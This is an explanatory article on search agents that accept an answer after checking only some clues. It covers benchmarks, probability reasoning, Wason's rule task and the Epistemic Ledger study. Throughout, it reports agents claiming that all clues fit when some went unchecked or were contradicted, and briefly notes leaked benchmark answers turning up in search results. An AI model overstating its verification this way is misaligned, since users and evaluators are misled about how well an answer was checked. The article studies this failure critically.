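# How language-model search agents accept an answer after checking only some of the clues

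## Multi-clue search questions and the failure to check every clue

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by searching the web. It sends a query to a search engine, reads the results, opens some of the pages and decides what to look up next, repeating these steps until it gives an answer. Companies often sell search agents as "deep research".

Some questions describe the answer through several conditions it must meet. For example, a user may half-remember a film or need a supplier that meets a list of requirements. Each condition is a clue, which most papers call a constraint. A candidate is a person, work, place or other thing that the agent is considering as the answer.

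On multi-clue questions, agents often find an early candidate that fits some of the clues and then answer as if it fitted all of them. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, use the term "illusory completion" for cases where an agent treats a question as solved although some clues are unchecked or contradicted. The answer may be wrong, and even if it is right, the agent has not found the evidence for part of it.

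### How a search agent works

Many search agents follow a pattern called ReAct, which dates from 2022. As Ko and colleagues set it out, the model writes a thought, takes an action and receives an observation, over and over. A thought is a passage of reasoning in ordinary text. An action is a search, a request to open a page, or the final answer. An observation is whatever comes back, such as a list of results or the text of a page. The full record of one attempt, which papers call a trajectory and which is here called a run, has the form

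(τ₀, a₀, o₀, τ₁, a₁, o₁, …, τₙ, aₙ)

where τ stands for a thought, a for an action and o for an observation. The last action, aₙ, is the answer. The model generates each new thought and action from everything in the record up to that point.

The model can choose to answer at any step. The basic loop has no component that compares the list of clues with the evidence so far, so a clue gets checked only if the model happens to search for it or if a page the agent opened for another reason settles it.

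Search runs can be long enough for an agent to lose track of a clue from the original question. Chen, Faria and colleagues, who train search agents in simulated environments in *DR Tulu 2*, note that a single run often needs hundreds of searches. Run length varies greatly between agents. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) mapped the searches of five agents on the same 150 hard questions. The median run ranged from about 6 searches for the least persistent agent to about 103 for the most persistent.

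The agent also has to decide when to stop, and nothing outside it signals that the search is complete. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) treat this decision as a separate ability in *DeepSearchQA*, a test of 900 research tasks. An agent that finds nothing on a clue must work out whether the fact does not exist or has not been found yet. Some of the agents they tested stopped too early.

### How question writers build multi-clue questions

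The best-known test of search agents is BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025. It contains 1,266 fact-seeking questions that are hard for both people and models, according to *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the test with a fixed collection of documents. Each question has a short answer, so a language model can grade an agent simply by comparing its final answer with the reference answer.

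Questions in this style should have answers that are hard to find but much easier to confirm once found. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) made this a rule for the people who wrote the 300 main questions in *K-BrowseComp*, a Korean test of the same kind. Their questions should be hard to answer by direct search, have answers that are easy to verify afterwards, and involve at least four steps or clues.

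One way to get this asymmetry is to write the question backwards, starting from a known answer. Lee and colleagues had an AI agent write a further 100 questions this way. The agent opened a web page, picked a fact on it as the answer and described that fact indirectly, leaving out the answer, the page's address and the most identifying name on the page. It then ran a few searches and rewrote the question if the answer turned up in the results. A draft was kept only if a second model could recover the answer from the full page and two more models, which could search the web but not open the page directly, both failed. Of 268 drafts, 100 were kept.

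Even when an answer is "easy to verify", checking it against every clue can be slow, so an agent that skips the last two clues saves real work. For their version of BrowseComp, Chen and colleagues needed documents that supported every clue in every question. They gave OpenAI's o3 model the questions and answers and asked it to find a page for each clue, which left 1,005 questions with a complete set of readable pages. Fourteen students then checked these clue by clue, marking the exact passage that justified each one. When o3's evidence was insufficient, the students searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. The work took more than 400 hours, or roughly 24 minutes for each of the 1,005 questions, and 830 passed.

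### Parallel and sequential clues

Clues are parallel when each can be checked directly against a candidate answer, in any order. One of the Korean questions asks for a song that is the fourth track on an album released in 2025, has a five-character title, and contains the Korean word for "it's okay" seven times in its lyrics. An agent with a candidate song can check the title, the track list or the lyrics first.

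Clues are sequential when the agent can check some of them only after resolving an earlier one. Another Korean question starts from item 29 of a 2018 mock university entrance exam. The agent must identify the literary work the item discusses, then the poet who wrote it, then the poet's tenth collection, and finally the title of the thirteenth poem in that book. Sang and colleagues give an example from BrowseComp in which the agent must get from a 2023 article to the recipient of a broadcasting award, then to a co-authored conference study, before it can identify a physical therapist.

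Sequential and parallel clues lead to different failures. In a sequential question, one wrong link misdirects all the later searches, so the agent may fail even if it carefully checks every remaining clue. When the clues are parallel, the agent can check any of them once it has a candidate answer, so a skipped check is easy to identify. Ko and colleagues therefore chose questions whose clues can be identified and verified one at a time.

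Real questions often mix the sequential and parallel kinds, and which kind is more common depends partly on which questions researchers pick. Sang and colleagues treated all 150 of their BrowseComp questions as sequential and took most of their parallel questions from another test.

### An invented example

The following question, the writer and the search results are all invented.

*Which novelist was born in a port city, trained as a pharmacist, published a first novel after the age of 40, won a regional literary prize in the 1970s, and had a sibling who played professional football?*

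All five clues are parallel. The agent begins with the most distinctive combination and searches for novelists who trained as pharmacists. The first result is a short biography of a writer who was born in a port city, worked in a pharmacy for years and published a first novel at 43. The biography does not mention prizes or siblings. The agent concludes that this is a strong match and answers with the writer's name, adding that all five clues fit.

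| Clue | Evidence in the run | Agent's final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Born in a port city | Biography confirms it | Fits |
| Trained as a pharmacist | Biography confirms it | Fits |
| First novel after 40 | Biography confirms it | Fits |
| Regional prize in the 1970s | None; no search | Fits |
| Sibling in professional football | None; no search | Fits |

Two more searches, one for the prize and one for the sibling, might have settled the matter. If the prize has a published list of winners and the writer is not on it for any year in the 1970s, that is counter-evidence, meaning evidence that the candidate fails a clue or that another candidate is right. The sibling clue is harder to check because short biographies often leave siblings out, so a search that finds none proves little. If neither search settled its clue, the agent could still name the writer, as long as it said that it had confirmed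 three clues and left two open.

A real run can go wrong even when the agent has already found evidence against its answer. In a BrowseComp run that Sang and colleagues examined, an agent built on the Qwen3-32B model linked the clues to the singer Bruno Mars and the duo Silk Sonic without any evidence for the link. Unlike the invented agent, which never looked for evidence on two of the clues, this agent kept collecting material about its candidate although its searches had returned facts that contradicted the question.

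### Anchoring and confirmation bias

Two terms from psychology help describe these errors. The first is anchoring, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. People estimating a quantity often start from an initial value and adjust it too little. In one demonstration, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65.

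"Anchoring" has a looser meaning for search agents because they are usually looking for a name and have no number to adjust. It means giving too much weight to the candidate or information the agent finds first.

In a 1998 review, the psychologist Raymond Nickerson defined confirmation bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour a belief or hypothesis one already holds. He had in mind people who do this without noticing, unlike a lawyer who builds a one-sided case on purpose. A search agent does the equivalent when it seeks or interprets evidence in ways that favour its current candidate answer. Searching for the candidate's name together with a clue can be part of a proper check, but disregarding a result that contradicts the candidate is a warning sign of bias.

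When applied to agents, both terms describe behaviour visible in a run. They do not imply that a language model has the psychology of the people in those studies. An agent might stick with its first candidate because that name recurs throughout the text from which the model generates its next step, because its training rewarded quick answers, or because the search engine never returned a page about the right person. The runs could look much the same in all three cases.

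### What benchmark scores measure

Leading models now answer about nine in ten BrowseComp questions correctly. The scores below come from OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026); R&D World (2026), a trade publication that took its figures from the developers' own documents; and a leaderboard that Steel.dev compiles.

| System | BrowseComp score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, several agents | 93.3% | R&D World |
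| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, four agents | 92.2% | Steel.dev |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3 | 91.2% | Steel.dev |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5, one agent | 88.0% | R&D World |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% | OpenAI |

Newer models followed in November 2026, with OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

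These figures measure only how often the final answer was right, because the grader does not assess whether the agent checked every clue. The original BrowseComp data contain only questions and answers, without the supporting pages needed to assess this. If the writer in the invented example happened to be the right one, the agent would score full marks with two of its five clues unchecked. Ko and colleagues call a final answer given with clues still unchecked "underverified", whether or not it is right.

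An agent can also find the answer without seeing most of the evidence. In the collection that Chen and colleagues built, each question has on average 6.1 documents that support its clues, but only 2.9 that contain the answer. An agent that opens a document containing the answer and recognises a plausible name can stop without opening the rest.

An agent can also reach a right answer without working through the clues. BrowseComp answers have leaked onto the public web through academic papers, blog posts and code repositories, and Anthropic warns in *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) that a model taking the test can come across them in its search results. An agent may also start from an answer already in the model's memory and use the web mainly to confirm it, as The Decoder describes in *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*.

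Models that score high on BrowseComp can score much lower on other tests of the same type. GPT-5.5 scored 84.4% on BrowseComp but 45.67% on the 300 main Korean questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 83.4% to 30%. Unchecked clues may account for some of that drop. Lee and colleagues list "constraint-tracking failure" among the errors they saw, where the model finds candidates that fit in part but fails to satisfy all the clues. But they also allowed only ten searches per question, and the agents had to navigate Korean websites and read tables and rankings there, which could also have lowered the scores. We can't tell from the two scores how much each cause contributed.

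## Why matching some clues does not identify the answer

The agent in the invented example named its novelist after confirming three of the five clues. Those three clues identify the novelist only if no other novelist fits all three. Real agents also stop at partial matches. *From Crawled to Published* (2025), which proposes a web architecture that publishers control, tested a web-search agent on BrowseComp-Plus questions. Of the 63 questions the agent failed, it left 33 unanswered and answered the other 30 with a person, place or work that fitted only some of the clues. It cited at least one source for each wrong answer.

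### How the probability rises with each clue

Suppose, for illustration, that a question describes exactly one of 10,000 novelists. This target fits every clue, and each clue also fits one in ten of the other 9,999. The clues are independent, so a novelist who fits one is no more or less likely to fit another.

On average, 9,999 × 10⁻ᵏ of the other novelists fit the first k clues. If a novelist drawn at random turns out to fit k clues, the probability that this is the target is therefore

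1 / (1 + 9,999 × 10⁻ᵏ)

| Clues passed | Other novelists who still fit, on average | Probability that the candidate is the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,999 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 100 | 1% |
| 3 | 10 | 9% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 91% |

After three clues, about ten wrong novelists still fit alongside the right one. The agent in the example stopped there, with roughly a one in eleven chance of being right. If its candidate had also passed the prize and sibling checks, that chance would have been 91%.

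Search engines tend to favour well-known people, so the first result is not a random draw. Question writers may avoid targets that come up easily, as Lee and colleagues did. When they do, the first candidate's chances of being correct could be worse than those in the table.

### Clues that add little

Real clues often overlap. Suppose the fourth clue fits half of the wrong novelists who passed the first three, instead of one in ten. About five of them then remain, and the probability rises from 9% to only about 17%, compared with 50% for an independent clue. A clue's value depends on how many of the remaining wrong candidates it rules out, so one that fits them all adds nothing.

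An agent learns little from finding a clue that was already in its search query. If it searches for novelists who trained as pharmacists, finding the pharmacy training in a writer's biography only confirms that the writer matches the query, as every other proper result would. The clue should count once. An agent that counts it both as the reason it found the writer and as confirmation would put its chance of being right at 50% when it is still 9%. Two checks that share the same error can inflate confidence in a similar way.

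A search that finds nothing about a clue shouldn't count as a match. In *FineVerify*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of counting it as one. Their system collects four attempts at a question, checks each answer against every clue and labels the clue "supported", "not found" or "contradicted". It picks the answer with the highest score. When only supported clues earned credit, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 60.5% of 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions right. When "not found" earned the same credit as "supported", its accuracy fell to 50.5%, one percentage point above its accuracy with a single attempt. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell less, from 66.5% to 64.5%.

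### What one failed clue can do

The correct answer must fit every clue, so firm evidence that a candidate fails one clue rules it out, no matter how many others it fits. In the example, the list of prize winners could provide that evidence.

Sources make mistakes, though, so a contradicted clue rarely rules out a candidate for certain. Suppose a candidate has matched four independent clues and has a 50% chance of being the right person, but a web page contradicts the fifth. If such pages wrongly contradict the right person one time in twenty, and contradict a wrong person nine times in ten, the candidate's chance falls to about 5%. That is low enough to justify looking at other candidates, but a second source might still show that the page was wrong.

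The question itself can also be wrong. While building BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues found a BrowseComp question about a book whose author later returned to acting, but the author and the actor were two people with the same name. An agent that checked this clue properly would have reason to reject the answer that the grader counts as correct. Other questions had several valid answers, although each was assumed to have only one. Even after the students' checks, Zhao and colleagues found errors in 10 of the 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions they sampled, including reference answers that failed a requirement and questions with more than one fully supported answer.

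### Wason's number task

People can also become confident after a series of matches that eliminate no alternatives. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover the rule, the students wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and learned whether each set fitted. They were supposed to announce a rule only when they were highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

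One student tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. All four sets fitted the rule, and the student announced that each number was two more than the last. The actual rule was that the numbers go up, so sets that go up in twos could not have exposed the mistake. The student found the right rule only after four wrong announcements, by trying 1, 4, 9.

Six of the 29 students got the rule right at their first announcement, after trying an average of eight sets. The 22 who first announced a wrong rule had tried an average of 3.7. Wason also calculated the ratio of sets that were incompatible with the students' stated reasons to sets that were compatible. It averaged 1.79 among the six and 0.24 among the 22.

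Wason designed the task so that confirming evidence alone would almost certainly mislead people. The results therefore show how people can go wrong when many narrower rules fit the same examples, but not that looking for a match is a bad strategy in general.

### When looking for a match is a good test

In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) argued that much of what psychologists called confirmation bias was a "positive test strategy". A positive test examines a case that should have the property if the hypothesis is right, while a negative test examines one that should lack it. A student who thinks the numbers must go up in twos runs a positive test by trying 6, 8, 10 and a negative test by trying 2, 4, 7.

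In Wason's task, that guess was narrower than the true rule, so only negative tests could refute it. If the true rule had been "consecutive even numbers", the guess would have been too broad, and only a positive test such as 1, 3, 5 could have refuted it. Klayman and Ha concluded that a good tester picks the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong, whether the test is positive or negative.

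Positive tests are often better when the property is rare and the hypothesis covers about the right number of cases. If the property and the hypothesis each cover a share t of cases, a positive test is (1 − t)/t times as likely as a negative one to refute the hypothesis. For example, suppose 1% of people have a disease and a doctor's hypothesis marks 1% of people as likely to have it, but half of those marked are healthy. Examining a marked person reveals an error half the time, while examining an unmarked person reveals one about once in 200 tries.

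By this standard, searching for a candidate's name together with an unchecked clue is a sensible positive test, since nine in ten wrong candidates in the novelist example would fail it. Searching for the pharmacy training again is also a positive test, but it is useless because the candidates were found by searching for that training and should all pass. Klayman and Ha describe the same mistake in studies of how people judge personality. Participants trying to find out whether someone was an extrovert often asked what the person would do to liven up a party, which introverts and extroverts answer in much the same way.

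If the question might have several answers, the agent also has to search for other people who fit all the clues. Checking the first candidate more thoroughly cannot show whether anyone else fits.

### Language models and the number task

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version of Wason's task. Each game began with three numbers that fitted four plausible rules, one of which was the hidden rule. On each of up to 45 turns, the model guessed the rule, proposed three new numbers and learned whether they fitted the hidden rule. The study used 80 test games and eleven model set-ups. Five set-ups answered directly, and six wrote out their reasoning first, which developers call thinking mode. Three Qwen models took part in both modes.

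Success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen model without thinking to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every set-up proposed more tests that agreed with its current guess than went against it. Wason's ratio ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and set-ups with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often.

However, a low ratio can't fully explain failure. In thinking mode, all three Qwen models found more rules even though their ratios fell. The largest model's success rate rose from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

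Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts based on methods that had helped people. The first told the model to take a property of its last three numbers and construct a set with the opposite property. The second asked it to find two rules, one for sets that fit and one for sets that don't. Across the six thinking set-ups, the prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%. Without thinking, the first prompt raised average success from about 19% to 25%, but the second lowered it to 13%.

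Training could produce some of the same behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen models on tests the models had proposed under the "opposites" prompt, and the models then succeeded more often even when they weren't given the prompt. They also did better on a different puzzle, which involves working out which objects switch on a machine. The small model also got better at correcting its own mathematics. With up to five retries, it solved 60% of the problems on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, compared with 33% for the version without this training. The large model's gains in mathematics were not statistically significant.

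In 1,200 rule-discovery games, *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) similarly found that models were much less likely to succeed when a larger share of their tests were positive. In both studies, the model could invent any test and get an immediate answer. A search agent has to find a page relevant to the clue, and that page may not exist. Jhaveri and colleagues list question answering and tool use among the settings that still need testing.

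### When stopping early makes sense

Checking every clue isn't always worthwhile. *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* (Xia, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the answer as the intersection of several sets, one for each clue. For a question about Alan Turing, the sets might be people born in London, Cambridge graduates, and people who received a PhD from Princeton in 1938. A question is "overdetermined" when one or a few of its clues leave only one possible answer. Checking the remaining clues then can't change the result unless an earlier check was wrong.

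It is hard for the agent to tell when it has checked enough clues to identify the answer. A clue that names a prize and a year may identify a novelist on its own, but "born in a port city" does not. For clues between these extremes, the agent has to estimate how many other people would fit, often without a list of them. How certain it needs to be also depends on what the answer is for. A 91% chance of being right may be enough for someone trying to remember a film but too low for someone choosing a supplier.

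Extra searches often add little. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, varied the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search, peaked at about seven and then levelled off, while the combined amount of text processing and searching per correct response kept rising. On unanswerable questions, more searching made the model less likely to say that it didn't know. Many of the answerable questions came from tests of ordinary factual knowledge, so the peak at seven doesn't show how many searches a question with many obscure clues needs. *SAAS* (2026), a paper on training agents to search less, reports that the share of searches made after an agent already had enough evidence rose to about 50% during standard training.

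Luo (2026), in *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, studied Search-R1, an agent trained to search in several rounds, on a sample of 200 questions that combine facts from different Wikipedia pages. The agent made 27.3% of its searches when it could already produce the right answer from the text it had collected. On ten questions, it could have answered correctly earlier but went on to give a wrong final answer.

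Luo trained a small model to stop the search early, but it achieved little of this reduction. Over 800 new questions, it cut the number of searches by 3.7%, and accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points. It stopped the agent early 69 times, and 27 of those stops failed Luo's safety test. A stop passed if the answer available at that point was right, even if the agent had left clues unchecked.

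### Conditions that a search engine cannot narrow down

Early stopping relies on clues that narrow the field. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called VERITAS that is designed to remove that help. An agent looking for a 2003 ballad by the singer Jay Chou that features piano can put all of these details into a query and get back a short list, so the search engine does much of the narrowing. VERITAS adds a condition based on a hash, a string of characters that a fixed formula computes from a piece of text. Computing the hash of a known name is easy, but working back from the hash to the name is practically impossible. Similar names have completely different hashes, so the string is useless as a search term.

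One task asks for a model that Google has published on the Hugging Face website and gives the hash of the model's name. The agent has to list Google's models, compute the hash of each name and compare it with the target. Every model on the list fits the ordinary clue, "published by Google", so that clue can't identify the right one. If the list has N models and the agent checks them in random order, it needs (N + 1)/2 checks on average. If it has time to check only T models, its chance of success is T/N.

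Wu and colleagues gave nine models four attempts at each task. GPT-5 solved 47.5% of the medium tasks and 20% of the hardest at least once, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 30% and 6.7%, respectively. Both models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to how the best current agents perform. In a separate experiment, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 43% of the time when it had to find one item by its hash, but only 22.1% when it had to find sixteen. Its success rate was also 22.1% when it had to list everything, which suggests that it covered the whole list in only about a fifth of its runs.

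These failures differ from accepting a partial match because a matching hash proves that the agent has found the target, while an ordinary clue usually fits other candidates too. VERITAS also let agents run code only once, to prevent endless trial and error with the hash. An agent that left the target off its list therefore could not check again, even if it would have kept looking.

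## Comparing what agents believe with what their searches showed, clue by clue

When no hash can confirm the answer, someone has to compare each clue with the search results to learn whether the agent checked them all. Ko and colleagues had a language model do this for ten agent set-ups. Their method, the Epistemic Ledger, also records whether the agent treated each clue as settled. This separates an agent that treats an unchecked clue as still open from one that treats its checking as complete.

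### How the Epistemic Ledger works

The ledger is a table that a judge model fills in from the recorded run. The judge is gpt-oss-120b, a publicly downloadable OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. It first splits the question into clues that an outside source could confirm. It then goes through the run step by step, adds each candidate answer that comes up, and makes two entries for each pair of candidate and clue.

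| Entry | Where the judge looks | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Search results and opened pages | Satisfied, refuted, unknown |
| Belief | The agent's written reasoning | Affirm, deny, unaddressed |

Evidence is "satisfied" if the search results show that the candidate meets the clue, "refuted" if they show that it doesn't, and "unknown" if they show neither. Belief, which covers only what the agent writes down, is "affirm" if the agent treats the clue as met, "deny" if it treats the clue as failed, and "unaddressed" if it has expressed no view.

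At each step, the judge updates the evidence entry from the latest search results, then reads the agent's next thought and updates the belief entry. Whenever the judge records a definite value, it must quote the words that justify that value. If the agent misreads a page, the two entries will differ, and the ledger shows at which step that happened.

The judge also marks each candidate as "active" while the agent is focusing on it, "stored" if the agent has mentioned it and moved on, or "rejected" once the agent has ruled it out. Only the active candidate matters for the final verdict, because it is the one the agent commits to.

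If k is the final answer and C₁ to Cₙ are the clues, the answer is underverified when

E(k, Cᵢ) ≠ satisfied, for at least one clue Cᵢ

where E is the evidence entry at the end of the run. The underverified answer rate is the share of questions on which the agent gives such an answer.

This formula does not include what the agent believes. An agent that named the novelist in the invented example but said it had confirmed only three of the five clues would still have given an underverified answer. Ko and colleagues diagnose illusory completion when a clue is refuted or unknown but the agent has affirmed it or left it unaddressed. They therefore count silence about a clue as treating it as settled.

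### Four patterns of illusory completion

Three of the four patterns follow directly from the final entries for a clue.

| Evidence | Agent affirms the clue | Agent leaves it unaddressed | Agent denies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Bare assertion | Premature exit | None |
| Refuted | Overlooked refutation | Overlooked refutation | None |

The fourth, stagnation, applies when a run ends with at least one clue still unknown and no change in the evidence or belief entries for the active candidate over the last three steps. Ko and colleagues meant it to flag agents that repeat much the same search until they give up, but it could also flag an agent that tried three different, sensible searches and found nothing.

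Ko and colleagues illustrate the patterns with a question that has four clues. The first search returns evidence that three singers, Drake, Justin Bieber and The Weeknd, all meet the first clue. The agent settles on Drake and leaves the other two stored. A later search contradicts the third clue for Drake, but the agent doesn't comment on it. It also searches in circles without learning anything new. When it answers "Drake", the ledger looks like this:

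| Clue | Evidence for Drake | Agent's belief | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satisfied | Affirm | None |
| 2 | Unknown | Affirm | Bare assertion |
| 3 | Refuted | Unaddressed | Overlooked refutation |
| 4 | Unknown | Unaddressed | Premature exit |

This run shows all four patterns, including the circular searching. The contradiction on the third clue was by itself a reason to drop Drake and go back to the two stored singers.

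Another of their examples shows how an agent can come to believe something its searches didn't establish. The question asks which rabbi worked for both Keneseth Israel, a congregation in Philadelphia, and Beth Israel in West Hartford, Connecticut. The first round of searches turned up Stephen Fuchs, senior rabbi at Beth Israel from 1997 to 2011. Every query in the next three rounds combined his name with Keneseth Israel. The results mentioned that he had officiated at a wedding, in a snippet that also included the name Keneseth Israel. The agent took this to mean that he had served there and gave his name as the answer. The right answer was Abraham J. Feldman, who worked at Keneseth Israel from 1920 to 1925 and then at Beth Israel until 1968.

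Searching for Fuchs together with Keneseth Israel was a reasonable test of the open clue. The agent's mistakes were treating a wedding as evidence of a job and repeating the search almost word for word instead of looking for other rabbis.

Whether an unchecked clue counts as a bare assertion or a premature exit depends on how much the agent writes. The agent in the novelist example claimed that all five clues fitted, so the two it hadn't checked, the prize and the sibling, would count as bare assertions. If it had named the writer without mentioning those two clues, they would have counted as premature exits.

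### The questions and the agents

Ko and colleagues collected 215 English questions from five existing tests: 99 from BrowseComp, 43 from DeepSearchQA, 33 from FRAMES, 28 from LiveDRBench and 12 from WebWalkerQA. They used gpt-oss-120b to break each question into the things it refers to and the conditions on each. They kept questions with at least three parallel clues about a single unknown answer.

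Sorting questions this way takes some judgement. Sang and colleagues treated every BrowseComp question in their sample as sequential, but Ko and colleagues judged 99 questions from the same test to be parallel.

Six of the ten set-ups used models trained specifically to search. The strongest of these was Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter agent from Alibaba. The other four used two general models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, with instructions for searching but no further training. Each model had one set-up with a plain ReAct loop and one with Search-o1, a method that summarises the search results before the model continues reasoning.

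Each agent could take up to 100 turns and received ten results per search. Four of the trained agents and both ReAct set-ups could also open pages, but Search-R1, HybridDeepSearcher and Search-o1 used only search results. GPT-5 compared the final answers with the reference answers.

### How often answers were underverified

| Agent | Right | Underverified | Right but underverified |
|---|---|---|---|
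| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7% | 52.1% | 19% |
| ReAct with gpt-oss-120b | 39.1% | 76.3% | 22% |
| ReAct with gpt-oss-20b | 36.3% | 62.8% | 8% |
| WebExplorer | 36.3% | 72.6% | 15% |
| Search-o1 with gpt-oss-120b | 34.4% | 65.6% | 13% |
| Search-o1 with gpt-oss-20b | 24.2% | 76.3% | 11% |
| DR-Tulu | 17.2% | 90.2% | 10% |
| HybridDeepSearcher | 16.3% | 86.5% | 7% |
| Search-R1 | 13.0% | 93.5% | 8% |
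| ASearcher | 7.0% | 94.9% | 5% |

All percentages are out of the 215 questions. Even the most accurate agent left at least one clue unsupported in more than half of its answers.

More accurate agents generally had fewer underverified answers. Ko and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models verify clues better, but part of the link comes from the measure itself. If a question has only one right answer, any other answer must fail at least one clue, so the searches should not be able to support it fully. Search-R1 got 87% of the questions wrong, and nearly all of those answers were bound to count as underverified, so we learn little from its underverified rate of 93.5% beyond its accuracy.

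The correct answers are more informative because an agent could in principle have verified every one of them. Tongyi DeepResearch answered 122 questions correctly, but 41 of those answers, or a third, had at least one unsupported clue. These 41 make up the 19.1% of all answers shown in the table. For ReAct, the share of correct answers with an unsupported clue was about a fifth with the smaller model and more than half with the larger one.

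Tongyi DeepResearch's answers were also more likely to be correct when fully verified (about 79%) than when underverified (37%). This doesn't show that more checking would have corrected the wrong answers. A question about an obscure person can be hard both to answer and to verify because few pages mention them.

### How the patterns shift with training and model size

A run can show several patterns, so their percentages do not add up to 100. For ReAct with gpt-oss-120b, premature exit occurred in 60% of runs and stagnation in 56%, so at least 16% showed both. This can happen when an agent keeps searching for one clue and never checks another.

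Ko and colleagues compared three agents trained with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns rewards. Accuracy rose from Search-R1 to WebExplorer to Tongyi DeepResearch, and bare assertion and premature exit became much less common. But overlooked refutation became more common, and stagnation persisted.

An agent can overlook a contradiction only if its searches have returned one, and agents that search more will find more of them, so the rise in overlooked refutation doesn't necessarily mean worse judgement. The three agents also differ in more than their training. Search-R1 has 7 billion parameters, WebExplorer has 8 billion and Tongyi DeepResearch has 30 billion, and Search-R1 could not open pages.

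Tongyi DeepResearch also differed from the untrained ReAct agent with gpt-oss-20b:

| Pattern | Tongyi DeepResearch | ReAct with gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | 33% | 55% |
| Bare assertion | 20% | 7% |
| Stagnation | 40% | 34% |

Ko and colleagues suggest that trained agents search longer and so touch on more of the clues, but still answer without enough evidence. Some premature exits then become bare assertions. The same shift would appear if training only taught the model to go through the clues in writing before answering, because a clue that the agent mentions and affirms no longer counts as unaddressed. The pattern percentages can't distinguish between these explanations.

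The comparison by size is cleaner because gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b belong to the same family and ran under the same two methods. With Search-o1, the larger model had fewer premature exits (47% versus 61%) but more bare assertions (27% versus 20%). With ReAct, all four patterns were more common in the larger model, including premature exit (60% versus 55%) and stagnation (56% versus 34%).

The larger ReAct agent got about six more questions right than the smaller one, but gave 29 more underverified answers. The share of answers that were both right and fully verified was 17% for the larger agent and 28% for the smaller one. The two agents searched for about as long, averaging 43.8 and 41.4 turns. The larger model may have verified less because it recognised more answers from memory, but the experiment did not test this.

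### How far to trust the judge

These results depend on a language model judging the runs correctly. To test this judge, Ko and colleagues sampled 30 questions, half marked by the judge as verified and half as underverified. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw the question, the search results and the agent's answer, and decided whether the results supported every clue. Each case received three votes. Individual votes matched the judge's label 93% of the time, and the majority vote matched it in all 30 cases.

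That is a good result, but the sample was small and easy. Even with 30 out of 30 correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. To keep the work manageable, the researchers chose only runs with fewer than six searches or page visits. Tongyi DeepResearch averaged 48 turns in the main experiment, and the judge has far more text to track in a run of that length. The workers also did not check the belief entries or the four patterns, so those percentages depend on the judge alone.

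In a second check, the team examined 37 answers that the judge had marked as fully verified but that did not match the reference answer. These came from ReAct with LiveLedger, a remedy from the same paper that shows the agent the state of its clues as it searches. The team used ChatGPT 5.2 with web search to help work out what had gone wrong.

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| The answer was right but missing from the reference answers | 24 |
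| The agent made a reasoning error, such as naming an event when the question asked for a date | 6 |
| The source was unreliable or out of date | 5 |
| The judge recorded evidence that the results did not contain | 2 |

Only two of the 37 cases were due to judge errors. The review included no answers that the judge had marked as underverified, so it could detect where the judge was too lenient but not how often it missed evidence that was there.

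Two features of the set-up could bias the judge. It is instructed to record evidence only from the search results, but its input also includes the agent's reasoning before and after the search. A confident claim in that reasoning might sway it towards "satisfied", which would make the underverified rate too low. The judge also uses the same model as two of the agents, so it may repeat their misreadings. It shows no obvious sign of favouring them, as one of the two had an underverified rate of 76.3%.

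The instructions also let the judge mark a clue as refuted when a well-aimed search finds no proof of it, although finding none may prove very little, as the sibling clue in the novelist example showed. This rule affects how many cases count as overlooked refutation but not the underverified rate, because refuted and unknown clues both count against the answer.

### Clues the model already knows

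An agent may leave a clue unchecked because the model learned in training that it holds. For example, a model may have learned where Drake was born and not need to search for it. The ledger would still show "unknown", since only search results count as evidence. This may explain some of the 41 right but underverified answers from Tongyi DeepResearch.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the user needs. This doesn't make the answer less correct, but a user who wants to check the clue will find nothing in the run to support it, and remembered facts can be wrong.

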